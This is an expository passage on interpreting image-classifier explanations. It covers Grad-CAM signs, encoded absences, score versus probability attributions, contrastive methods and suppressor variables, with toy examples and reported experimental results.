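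The importance α determines only the column of the table. The Grad-CAM rule takes the row from its first premise, that neurons detect concepts, and so places every concept in the top row. This assumption is usually fair for the concept a neuron is named after, because the naming methods choose names that fit the neuron's strongest activations. But one neuron can have concepts in both rows. The methods would probably name the fourth neuron in the example "shelf", and the rule would then correctly imply that shelves raise the bookstore score. The explanation would leave out food, which also changes that neuron's activation.

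The table also covers only one neuron at a time. Food in a picture will change other neurons too, and its total effect on the score is the sum of its effects through all of them.

### Activations below zero

Concepts in the table's top row can activate an inactive neuron, but those in the bottom row can't lower its activation, because ReLU already sets it to 0. How easily a concept can activate the neuron depends on its value before ReLU, which neither the activation nor α shows. If the water neuron's value is −0.1 on the bookstore image, a pond that adds 1 raises the activation to 0.9 and lowers the score by 0.9. If the value is −5, the same pond raises it only to −4, so the activation stays at 0 and the score doesn't change.

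*Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of one family of neurons, asks whether an inactive neuron in InceptionV1 is often strongly inhibited or just on the verge of activating.

Calculating importance from the values before ReLU would not avoid the problem. The gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero, so the water neuron's importance would be zero on this image. It would disappear from the list of negative neurons, even though water could still lower the score.

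Some newer networks replace ReLU with smoother functions that allow activations slightly below zero. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) has a minimum of about −0.17, and the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU, also called Swish) has a minimum of about −0.28. If the water neuron had an activation of −0.17 and a weight of −1, it would add 0.17 to the bookstore score. The absence of water would then contribute to the score, and setting the activation to zero would lower the score.

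The outputs of these functions also fall before they rise as the input increases. When the input to SiLU rises from −5 to about −1.3, its output falls from −0.03 to −0.28. A water neuron's activation could therefore drop with a little water and rise with more. The effects are small, and Hesse and colleagues treat both functions as smooth variants of ReLU that can represent absences in the same way.

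Hesse and colleagues see more of a problem with functions that allow large negative values, such as tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. A network with such a function could represent the presence of water by a strongly negative activation and its absence by a positive one. With a negative weight, water would then raise the score, as in the bottom right cell of the table. They leave such cases to future work and warn that misreading them could lead people to correct a model wrongly.

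### Inhibition between neurons

A concept can lower a neuron's activation only if the network connects the two with a negative sign. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe several such connections in InceptionV1. One slice of a filter connects a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one where the slice's weights are positive and inhibits it where they are negative.

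Their car neuron looks for windows at the top of its part of the image and wheels at the bottom. A made-up set of weights shows how inhibition can produce this preference. Suppose the connection from a wheel neuron has a weight of 1 in the bottom half and −1 in the top half, and the connection from a window neuron has the opposite weights:

| Picture | From wheels | From windows | Car neuron after ReLU |
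|---|---|---|---|
| Car the right way up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Car upside down | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Windows above, more wheels above them | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last picture, removing the wheels would raise the car neuron's activation from 0 to 1. "Wheel" is too coarse a concept to have one effect on a neuron like this, so wheels belong in the top row of the sign table when they are at the bottom of the neuron's field, and in the bottom row when they are at the top.

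A curve detector receives positive weights from earlier neurons that detect curves at a similar angle, and negative weights from earlier neurons that detect curves facing the opposite way. This holds at every point along the curve.

InceptionV1 also has two parallel pathways for dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Over three layers, each pathway inhibits the other, and then later neurons respond to both. A right-facing head therefore lowers the activation of the left-facing neurons, but it also activates the right-facing pathway, so the later neurons still respond. If we looked only at a left-facing neuron with a positive importance for "beagle", we might wrongly conclude that a right-facing head counts against beagles.

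Olah and colleagues read these relationships from the weights, which give direct evidence of how the network computes the activations. They describe only a few hand-picked circuits, so their work doesn't show how common inhibition is.

### A definition of encoded absence

Hesse and colleagues set out to study inhibition more systematically in *What is Missing?* They call it an encoded absence when introducing a concept into an image lowers a neuron's activation. In their notation, C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, x is everything else in the image, and f_j is the activation of neuron j. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept in the context x if

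f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0])

A neuron may encode an absence in one picture but not in another. For example, the shelves-without-food neuron encodes the absence of food when there are shelves, but in a picture without shelves its activation is 0 whether or not there is food.

The definition also applies to the network's output. Water lowers the bookstore score, so that score encodes the absence of water, even though the water neuron encodes its presence. The bookstore score also encodes the absence of sky and food, but of the three, only the absence of food is also encoded by a neuron in the last convolutional layer.

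In the definition, a concept is any family of image patterns with a common effect on the neuron. It doesn't need a name, or even to make sense to people. This makes the definition easy to satisfy, which matters for the claim that encoded absences are common.

Hesse and colleagues describe a simple way to build such a neuron. The neuron needs a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation for the concept to suppress. That activation can come from another concept, such as the shelves in the example above, from an average over the previous layer, or from the bias, which works even if the rest of the picture is empty.

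They first tried this on a hand-built network based on a model of motion detection in fruit flies. Some of a fly's neurons respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. This helps the fly tell ordinary rightward motion from an approaching predator, whose image expands in several directions at once.

The network takes two video frames and has one channel for each direction of motion. Its first output subtracts the right-to-left channel from the left-to-right channel, and its second output averages the two. If each channel is 1 when it detects motion and 0 otherwise, the outputs are 1 and 0.5 for left-to-right motion, and 0 and 1 for motion in both directions. The higher output gives the correct class in both cases, but only because the first output encodes the absence of right-to-left motion.

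A network can also learn to do this by itself. Hesse and colleagues trained a convolutional network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. They used 20,000 images of 32×32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels on black, and half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had two layers with two channels each and no biases.

After training, one channel in the first layer responded to green and the other to red and blue. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel, as in the recipe. This output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel, and adding a green pixel lowered the average to −0.11.

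Since the network has no biases, a completely black image would give 0 for both outputs. The "no green pixel" output therefore depends on some red or blue being present, although these colours are irrelevant to the class. The "green pixel" output has roughly mirrored weights, so red pixels lower it. By the definition, it encodes the absence of red, even though red is irrelevant to the task. An encoded absence can therefore be a side effect of how the weights balance rather than a meaningful part of how the network solves its problem.

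Hesse and colleagues could add a green pixel without changing anything else, so this test was clean, but it was also very small. They trained the network five times because it did not always learn the task, and they report the best run.

### Why explanations leave out absent concepts

Methods that attribute a class score to pixels usually explain that score on a picture of the same class. In an example from Hesse and colleagues, a network may recognize an Irish setter partly by not finding features of other breeds, such as a spaniel's snout. A heat map of an Irish setter photograph can't show those features because they aren't in the photograph.

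To reveal negative evidence, non-target attribution calculates the attribution for a class on pictures of other classes. In the toy classifier, the water neuron contributes 0 to the bookstore score of a bookstore image. On a waterfall picture with a water activation of 2, it contributes −2 to the bookstore score, so a heat map for "bookstore" can show the water as negative evidence.

This matters less for a list of neurons sorted by α. With pooling and a linear layer, the water neuron's α is −1/Z on both pictures, so the bookstore image is enough to find it. The shelves-without-food neuron is harder to interpret because its contribution to the bookstore score is never negative, even on a picture of a supermarket. To see that it depends on the absence of food, one has to trace the attribution back to an earlier layer or to the pixels.

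Another option is to find what lowers a neuron's activation most. Feature visualisation and the naming methods rely on the strongest responses, where the suppressing concept is missing. Hesse and colleagues instead minimise the value before the activation function, because ReLU sets all negative values to zero. In the fly-inspired network, the patch with the lowest value for the first output showed motion from right to left, which was absent from the patches with the highest values.

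They also tried an existing counterfactual method on the green-pixel network. This method searches for patches to swap between two pictures so that the prediction changes. It correctly found the green pixel, but that doesn't show whether the network relied on the presence of green for one class, its absence for the other, or both.

A negative value in non-target attribution doesn't prove that a concept suppresses the neuron, because gradients can be noisy. That interpretation also assumes that removing the concept would leave something neutral in its place. With 1,000 classes, calculating attributions for each class on pictures of all the others may also take too much computation.

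To reduce the work, Hesse and colleagues took the ten patches that activated each ResNet-50 channel least and calculated attributions only on the photographs containing them. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random photographs. The difference is in the expected direction, but a single negative value is weak evidence because the figure for random photographs is also high. They suggest that this high figure reflects both noise and suppressing features in the random photographs.

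### Inserting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in ordinary image classifiers by inserting patches into photographs and measuring how the neurons' activations changed. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 ImageNet validation photographs with the highest average activation and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each.

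Some patches were random, which controls for the damage that any pasted square might do. Others were among the eight patches that activated the channel most or least. The table gives the average activation over all channels and photographs:

| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

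Random patches lowered the activation by about a tenth. The least activating patches lowered it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Larger patches had a larger effect. At 64×64 pixels, the least activating ones brought the average activation down to −0.38 in VGG19 and −0.09 in ResNet-50, compared with 2.41 and 0.14 for random patches.

The test also included concepts from Mu and Andreas's logical formulas, some of which contain a NOT. If "NOT blue" meant that blue suppresses a neuron, inserting a blue patch should lower the neuron's activation more than inserting a random patch. The excluded concepts showed no suppression beyond that of random patches. For the VGG19 channels with a NOT in their formula, the average activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of the excluded concept. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both.

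Hesse and colleagues also counted the channels on which the least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones. They found this effect in all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. They conclude that image classifiers systematically encode absences.

These counts are less impressive than they look, because nearly any neuron whose value varies between pictures should pass the test. The method searches a large collection of photographs for the patches with the lowest activation, then checks whether they lower the activation more than random patches do. Passing satisfies the definition only because the definition accepts any pattern that lowers the activation, however obscure. The size of the drop in activation is better evidence than the number of channels.

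Part of the measured suppression could have no effect on the class score, because the averages below zero show that the measurements come from before ReLU. Suppose a channel has a value of −1 in the corner of a photograph, and a patch lowers this to −20. The average before ReLU falls, but the activation in that corner after ReLU is 0 both times.

In a further experiment, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel in the penultimate layer for each validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. When they pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border of the photograph, the prediction changed in 84% of cases. With eight random patches in the same places, it changed in 8%.

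The 84% reflects more than suppression, because a patch that suppresses a collie channel may also add positive evidence for "German shepherd" by showing part of one. Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the test without letting any neuron become more active than it was on the original photograph. The prediction then changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

Suppression changes some predictions, but most of the changes in the first version depended on neurons becoming more active. Hesse and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they chose the patches to suppress just one channel. That seems reasonable, and a stronger attack on several channels might well change more predictions. But it would still show how much inserting a concept can lower a class's score, not how much the network relies on that concept's absence in ordinary photographs.

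The suppression varied in strength across ResNet-50. In the first of its four groups of layers, the average activation fell from 0.07 with random patches to 0.02 with the least activating ones. In the two middle groups, it only fell from 0.45 to 0.38 and from 0.24 to 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest this may be because the middle layers mainly build up features from things that are present, while the last layers use absences to decide between classes. They note that the suppression could be stronger if their measurements included the connections that carry earlier activations past a layer.

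Researchers examined the ResNet-50 channels that supplied at least 5% of a class's positive attribution. For each channel, they compared the image patches from that class that activated it most with the patches from all classes that activated it least. Channels that responded to features of one class were often suppressed by features of a closely related one. For example, one channel responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by Leonbergers, another dog breed.

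This would be a sensible way to separate similar classes, because finding no sign of a Leonberger makes "Border Collie" more likely even when the Border Collie's snout is hidden. It is also the study's best evidence that encoded absences correspond to things people can name, but the examples were selected. For each channel, Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of eight patches to give the pictures a common theme, and for two of the channels they show that the full eight contain several different concepts. Their definition also applies to directions, but they looked only at single neurons.

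### An absence that misleads a skin-lesion classifier

In the ISIC dataset of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a network can learn to use the patches as a shortcut. One way to prevent this is to penalise attribution that falls on the patches during training. The usual penalty applies to the correct class, so the network learns not to raise the benign score when a patch is present.

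The network can still take a second shortcut by lowering the malignant score when there is a patch, so that the absence of a patch counts as evidence of cancer. The usual penalty doesn't prevent this because it leaves out the malignant score of benign pictures. Hesse and colleagues added that score to the penalty.

They tested the idea on a version of the dataset in which every benign training photograph had an artificial coloured patch and no malignant one did. The training set had 1,168 photographs, half of them benign. They then measured accuracy with the patches on the benign photographs, as in training, with the patches on the malignant photographs instead, and without any patches. The figures are averages over five training runs:

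| Penalty in training | Patches on benign | Patches on malignant | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Benign score only | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Benign and malignant scores | 89% | 59% | 81% |

Without a penalty, the network learned little except to detect patches. The usual penalty raised accuracy on photographs without patches from 51% to 77%, but when the patches were moved to the malignant photographs, the network recognised only 17% of the malignant lesions. Penalising both scores raised this to 43%.

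Hesse and colleagues' penalty weakened the shortcut without eliminating it. The network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without patches and 43% with them, whereas a network that ignored the patches would do equally well on both. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalty removed the bias, and the network did reach 81% on photographs without patches, the same as a network trained only on such photographs. However, they chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on unbiased photographs, so the 81% may be slightly optimistic.

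The extended penalty also improved accuracy in other versions of the experiment. When only half of the training data had the bias, accuracy with the patches on malignant lesions was 46% with the usual penalty and 64% with the extended one. For a vision transformer trained on the fully biased data, the figures were 56% and 60%. The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

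The experiment also tests suppression more directly than the ImageNet photographs do, because the researchers knew which concept to add. Adding the usual coloured patch to malignant photographs lowered the average malignant score from −0.06 to −0.73. Inserting patches chosen for their low activation instead, as in the ImageNet test, lowered it to −0.98. Both edits lowered the score, which gives some support to the ImageNet results.

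The definition compares two images that differ only in the concept, and neither edit quite achieves this. Adding a patch of colour always covers some skin too. Removing a concept from an ordinary photograph is even harder, because whatever fills the gap may also affect the score.

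## Raising a class's score and raising its probability

The Grad-CAM rule is about the class score, but readers of an explanation usually want to know why the network predicted a class, or why its confidence was so high. The answer depends on the class's probability, which the softmax calculates from the scores of all the classes. A concept can raise a class's score and still lower its probability if it raises another class's score by more.

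The toy classifier's scores of 2.9, 1.95 and −1.4 give probabilities of 0.714 for bookstore, 0.276 for library and 0.010 for waterfall. The shelf neuron has a weight of 1.5 for library, so by the rule, shelves raise the library score. Suppose more shelves raise the neuron's activation from 1.5 to 2. The library score rises from 1.95 to 2.7, but the neuron's weight for bookstore is 2, so the bookstore score rises more, from 2.9 to 3.9, and the probability of library falls from 0.276 to 0.231.

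### The gradient of a log-probability

The logarithm of a probability always moves in the same direction as the probability, and its gradient is simpler. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p_c = S_c − log( Σ_j e^(S_j) )

where the sum runs over all classes. If the pooled activation F_k rises slightly, the first term changes at the rate w_k^c. In the second term, each e^(S_j) changes at the rate w_k^j × e^(S_j), and dividing by the total turns e^(S_j) into the probability p_j. The result is

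∂ log p_c / ∂F_k = w_k^c − Σ_j p_j × w_k^j

This is the class's own weight minus the average weight of all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. For the shelf neuron, the average is 0.714 × 2 + 0.276 × 1.5 + 0.010 × (−1) = 1.83. The log-probability of library therefore changes at a rate of 1.5 − 1.83 = −0.33, while its score changes at a rate of 1.5. The other neurons on the same image give these values:

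| Neuron | Weighted average | Bookstore score | Bookstore log-probability | Library score | Library log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1.83 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.5 | −0.33 |
| Water | −0.96 | −1 | −0.04 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Sky | −0.77 | −0.5 | 0.27 | −1.5 | −0.73 |

The sky neuron has a negative weight for bookstore, but more sky would make bookstore more probable. Painting over the sky raises the bookstore score by 0.1 and the library score by 0.3, so the probability of bookstore falls from 0.714 to 0.674.

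These signs depend on the image, although the weights are the same for every image. On a picture with a water activation of 1 and nothing else, waterfall has a probability of 0.965 and the average shelf weight is −0.90. Increasing the shelf activation would then raise the log-probability of library at a rate of 2.40, because the main rival is now waterfall, whose score shelves lower. In deeper networks, the same formula holds with α in place of the weights.

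### Predictions don't fix the sign of a weight

Suppose we add 2 to the water weight of every class in the toy classifier. The weights for bookstore, library and waterfall change from −1, −1 and 3 to 1, 1 and 5. If the test image has a water activation of 1, its scores rise from 1.9, 0.95 and 1.6 to 3.9, 2.95 and 3.6. The probabilities stay at 0.47, 0.18 and 0.35, because adding the same number to every score multiplies every e^(S_j) by the same factor, which cancels out in the softmax.

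Under the Grad-CAM rule, the absence of water raises the bookstore score in the original network, and the presence of water raises it in the altered one. Both statements are true of the scores, but the two networks give the same probabilities for every possible picture, so we can't infer anything about their predictions from the sign of the water weight.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use this argument against explaining a linear classifier by the weights of one class. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, call the reversal "sign collapse" and show that it can make a highlighted region vanish from a heat map. The argument also applies beyond linear layers. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every class score, in any network, can change the scores' gradients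 arbitrarily without changing the training loss.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a network that recognises a soccer ball so that every class score depends strongly on the activations in one corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores change, but maps computed from the softmax outputs stay the same.

Someone altered that network on purpose, so the case doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading signs. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* itself asks why gradients look so meaningful when they could just as well be arbitrary. But according to *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), training puts no pressure on a classifier to relate such common shifts systematically to image content.

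### What weight decay does to the common part

The best reply to the shift argument is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, which amounts to penalizing the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 for the toy classifier's water weights and 1 + 1 + 25 = 27 for the shifted ones. Among all the shifted versions, the weights −1.33, −1.33 and 2.67 have the smallest sum of squares, 10.67, and they add up to zero.

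Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, work out how a neuron's weights reach this state. For one training image, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to w_k^c is (p_c − 1) × F_k if c is the correct class and p_c × F_k if it isn't. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. A training step that raises the water weight of some classes must lower that of others by the same total, and without weight decay the sum never changes. With weight decay of strength λ, the sum after time t is

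Σ_c w_k^c(t) = e^(−λt) × Σ_c w_k^c(0)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The training images don't appear in the formula. Kunin and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the sums in its last layer followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

When each neuron's weights add up to zero across the classes, a positive weight means that the neuron raises this class's score more than the average class's, and a negative weight means that it raises this class's score less. The toy classifier's weights don't add up to zero, but we can subtract each neuron's average weight, which changes the bookstore weights to 1.17 for shelf, −1.33 for water and 0 for sky. The original −0.5 for sky only meant that sky lowers the bookstore score as much as it lowers the average score.

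The same interpretation applies to α in deeper networks. If each last-layer input's weights sum to zero across the classes, the sum of all class scores is the same for every image. The gradient of this sum is then zero everywhere, so the importances of any earlier neuron also sum to zero across the classes.

Whether a given network satisfies this depends on its training:

- The network needs a softmax with the usual cross-entropy loss, and the weight decay has to include the last layer. A penalty on absolute values instead of squares favours weights whose median is zero, not their mean.
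- Training has to last long enough. At a learning rate of 0.1, 40,000 steps with λ = 0.005 reduce the sum to practically nothing, but with λ = 0.0001 about 67% of it remains.
- The result is for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. It also holds with momentum, although with very high momentum the sum swings back and forth around zero. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of each weight separately, so the changes no longer have to add up to zero.
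- Nobody may have shifted the weights after training.

Slow decay may matter less than it seems, because networks usually start from random weights centred on zero. The average of 1,000 such weights is typically about 1/32 the size of a single weight, and a sum that starts near zero and never changes is almost as good as one that decays to zero.

Weight decay therefore handles the arbitrary signs fairly well, but a neuron can still raise a class's score while lowering its probability. Subtracting the averages leaves the library weight for shelf positive, at 0.67, yet more shelves still lower the log-probability of library at a rate of 0.33. With 1,000 classes, the average class is also an odd standard of comparison, because it mostly reflects classes that were never plausible for the picture.

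Oh and Noh instead freeze the trained network, add a copy of its final layers, and train the copy to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. Each answer comes from a sigmoid function, which turns one class's score into a probability independently of the other scores. Adding the same number to every score would now change the probabilities, so training does determine the signs.

They computed heat maps from the new branch, kept only the highlighted parts of each picture, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. For Grad-CAM on a VGG-16, the average drop fell from 56.1% to 10.0% on photographs of cars, but only from 38.9% to 35.7% on birds. Localization with Grad-CAM on ImageNet improved for VGG-16, from 37.0% to 44.7% correct, and got slightly worse for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. These tests give little evidence about negative importances, because the method sets them all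 to zero before drawing the map. The signs also belong to the new branch, not to the layer that made the prediction.

### Comparing two classes

A simpler way to remove the common shift is to subtract the importances of two classes:

α_k^c − α_k^d

This contrastive importance doesn't change when we add the same term to both classes' scores. It is the gradient of S_c − S_d, which equals log(p_c / p_d), so increasing the difference in scores makes class c more probable relative to class d.

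In the toy classifier, the bookstore weights minus the library weights are 0.5 for shelf, 0 for water and 1 for sky. Multiplying these differences by the activations gives 0.75 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.95, the gap between the two scores. Water has a weight of −1 for both classes, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The bookstore weights minus the waterfall weights are 3, −4 and −1.

The sky neuron now has five different importances for bookstore, each of which answers a different question:

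| Question | Formula | Sky neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the bookstore score this high? | w_k^c | −0.5 |
| Why is it higher than the average score? | w_k^c − average over classes | 0 |
| Why is bookstore this probable? | w_k^c − Σ_j p_j × w_k^j | 0.27 |
| Why bookstore and not library? | w_k^c − w_k^library | 1 |
| Why bookstore and not waterfall? | w_k^c − w_k^waterfall | −1 |

Adding the same number to every class's sky weight changes only the first value. Of the five values, only the one for probability depends on the picture. An explanation that lists "sky" as negative evidence for a bookstore answers the first question, and a reader comparing the bookstore with the library would draw the wrong conclusion.

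Contrastive heat-map methods go back at least to *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). The paper modifies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary method gave the same map for both classes, while the contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for the zebra class.

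*Finer-CAM* (2025) applies the idea to Grad-CAM by taking the gradient of S_c − γ × S_d, where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and γ = 1 gives the contrastive importance above. Values in between only partly cancel a shift common to both scores.

### Tests of class-contrastive explanations

Wang and Wang compare a class with all its rivals at once. Their weighted contrast is

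w_k^c − Σ_{j≠c} a_j × w_k^j

where a_j is the softmax over the other classes only, so that the strongest rivals count most. Multiplying this by 1 − p_c gives the gradient of the log-probability, so the two always have the same sign. In practice one only has to start the backward pass from the probability instead of the score, and this works for Grad-CAM and several other methods.

They first tested whether the pixel changes that raise a class's score most also raise its probability most. Using nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they changed the pixels very slightly along various gradients. Following the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy most. A larger rise in the score did not guarantee a larger rise in probability or accuracy. The gradient of the probability is naturally the best guide to raising the probability,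 but the test shows that the difference between raising the score and raising the probability is not limited to toy examples.

Their second test bears more directly on signs. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on five datasets of similar classes, such as bird species, and selected images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that a heat map marked as positive for a class, or only the negative ones, and blurred the rest. The table shows the second most probable class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes.

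| Dataset | Before | Positive kept, Grad-CAM | Positive kept, weighted | Negative kept, Grad-CAM | Negative kept, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

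Keeping only the regions that count against a class should make the class less probable. With ordinary Grad-CAM, it became more probable in all five datasets, and for birds the negative regions raised the probability slightly more than the positive ones did. Some of this increase may come from the blurring, which makes the network less certain and so pushes the relative probability towards 0.5. Blurring can't explain why the probability fell with the weighted version. Both versions combine the same feature maps and differ only in the neuron importances.

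Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work with their own code and got very similar numbers. On birds, keeping the negative regions changed the relative probability from 0.288 to 0.402 with Grad-CAM and to 0.199 with the weighted version. They found that the original paper had an error in an equation and reported a limit on pixel changes that was a third of the one used. They could not reproduce the look of the heat maps. In theirs, ordinary Grad-CAM gave much larger negative areas than positive ones, the opposite of what Wang and Wang describe.

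Both studies also tested subtracting the plain average of the other classes, and the maps for a few birds were almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps. This would be expected if weight decay had made the importances add up to zero over the 200 classes, because subtracting the average of the other 199 would then only multiply each importance by 200/199.

In Wang and Wang's experiments, explanations of the score were better at locating the object, while explanations of the probability were better at showing what distinguishes its class from similar ones. They don't conclude that probability is always the better choice.

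### Malamutes and huskies

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, look for the concepts that separate two classes. They collect activations from a hidden layer at the places that support each class, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart instead of subtracting importances. The classifier's weights define a direction from one class to the other. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to split the activations on one side into six concepts, which they illustrate with crops from photographs.

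To test whether the network responds to this direction, they shifted the activations of one class along it and checked whether the prediction changed to the other class. This worked for about 34% of randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet classes in an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 80% in one trained to resist adversarial attacks. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best of ten shift sizes for each pair.

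In the more robust network, separate explanations for Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies both showed noses, eyes and ears, and looked nearly identical. When the researchers stitched the six malamute crops into one picture, the network gave "malamute" a probability of only 0.14 and gave a higher probability to "Eskimo dog". The concepts that separated malamutes from huskies included paws on grass, plain grass and the tops of human heads. A picture made from crops of these distinguishing concepts got a probability of 0.50 for "malamute".

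To check the human heads, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 photographs that the network had labelled as huskies:

| Pasted into the corner | Siberian husky | Alaskan malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black shape | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the person made the two breeds equally probable on average, while a black shape in the same place lowered both a little. The same person appeared in every photograph, cut from a picture that the network had labelled as a malamute, so some other feature of the cut-out may have contributed.

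## Whether a class depends on the neurons that respond to its concepts

Pasting a person into a husky photograph changes the activations of many neurons. To test whether a class depends on one neuron, researchers change that neuron directly and keep the photograph the same.

Such experiments measure influence, which is different from association. A neuron is associated with a class if it is more active, or less active, on pictures of that class than on other pictures. It influences the class if changing its activation changes the class's score or the network's accuracy on the class. Naming a neuron after what it responds to most strongly gives evidence only of association. A carpet neuron might be active on most pictures of bookstores and still have a weight of zero for every class. Influence without association is harder to imagine, but it affects how we should interpret negative weights.

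### Neurons that correct other neurons

Suppose a bookstore classifier needs to know how much shelving a picture contains. One of its neurons responds to horizontal stripes, so it is active for shelves and for window blinds. Another responds to blinds, and slightly to shelves. If s is the amount of shelving and d the amount of blinds, the two activations are

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d + 0.2s

We assume that shelves and blinds occur independently of each other. To recover s exactly, the network needs weights for which w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = s in every picture. The blinds' contributions to the two neurons must cancel, so w₂ = −w₁. This leaves w₁ × (1 − 0.2) × s, which equals s if w₁ = 1.25. The weights are therefore 1.25 for the stripe neuron and −1.25 for the blinds neuron.

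| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Score (1.25x₁ − 1.25x₂) | Score without the blinds neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Blinds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Shelves and blinds | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds of picture are equally common, the blinds neuron has an average activation of 0.7 on pictures with shelves and 0.5 on pictures without them. Its activation has a correlation of about 0.2 with the presence of shelves, even though its weight for bookstores is negative.

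The weight reflects what the blinds neuron adds once we know the stripe neuron's activation. Among pictures with x₁ = 1, a high x₂ means the stripes are blinds. If we knew only x₂, a high value would be weak evidence for shelves. A high activation in a neuron with a negative weight can therefore be evidence for a class on its own, even though it is evidence against the class once we know the other neurons' activations.

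A stronger association doesn't help. If the second neuron's activation were d + 0.8s, its correlation with s would be about 0.62, but the weights would have to be 5 and −5.

The Grad-CAM rule fails here even if the neuron has the right name. Under the rule, a negative weight on a neuron named "blinds" means that the absence of blinds raises the bookstore score. But blinds raise both activations by 1, so adding or removing them changes the score by 1.25 − 1.25 = 0. The gradient is correct, because raising the second activation alone would lower the score, but blinds never raise it alone.

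The example adapts one that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) presents the original, in which the second feature is x₂ = d, which contains no signal, and the exact weights are 1 and −1. The second feature is a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

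Wilming and colleagues also work out a more general case with two classes, where both features contain random noise and only the first differs between the classes. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c, the weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c × σ₁/σ₂

The sign of the suppressor's weight depends only on how its noise correlates with the other feature's noise. A negative correlation makes the weight positive. For one choice of values, the suppressor gets a positive weight more than twice the informative feature's weight, so ranking features by weight wouldn't reveal the problem.

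### Which explanations give credit to a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They then derive how much importance various explanation methods assign to the suppressor in their two-class problem. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) all fail this criterion by giving the suppressor importance. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor.

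Ablation also fails. Wilming and colleagues analyse a version that sets a feature's weight to zero and measures how much the prediction error grows. Removing the suppressor increases the error because it no longer cancels the noise in the other feature.

The methods that pass rely on the statistics of the data as well as the model. Haufe and colleagues proposed one that replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the shelf example, this gives the blinds neuron a positive value, one fifth the size of the stripe neuron's.

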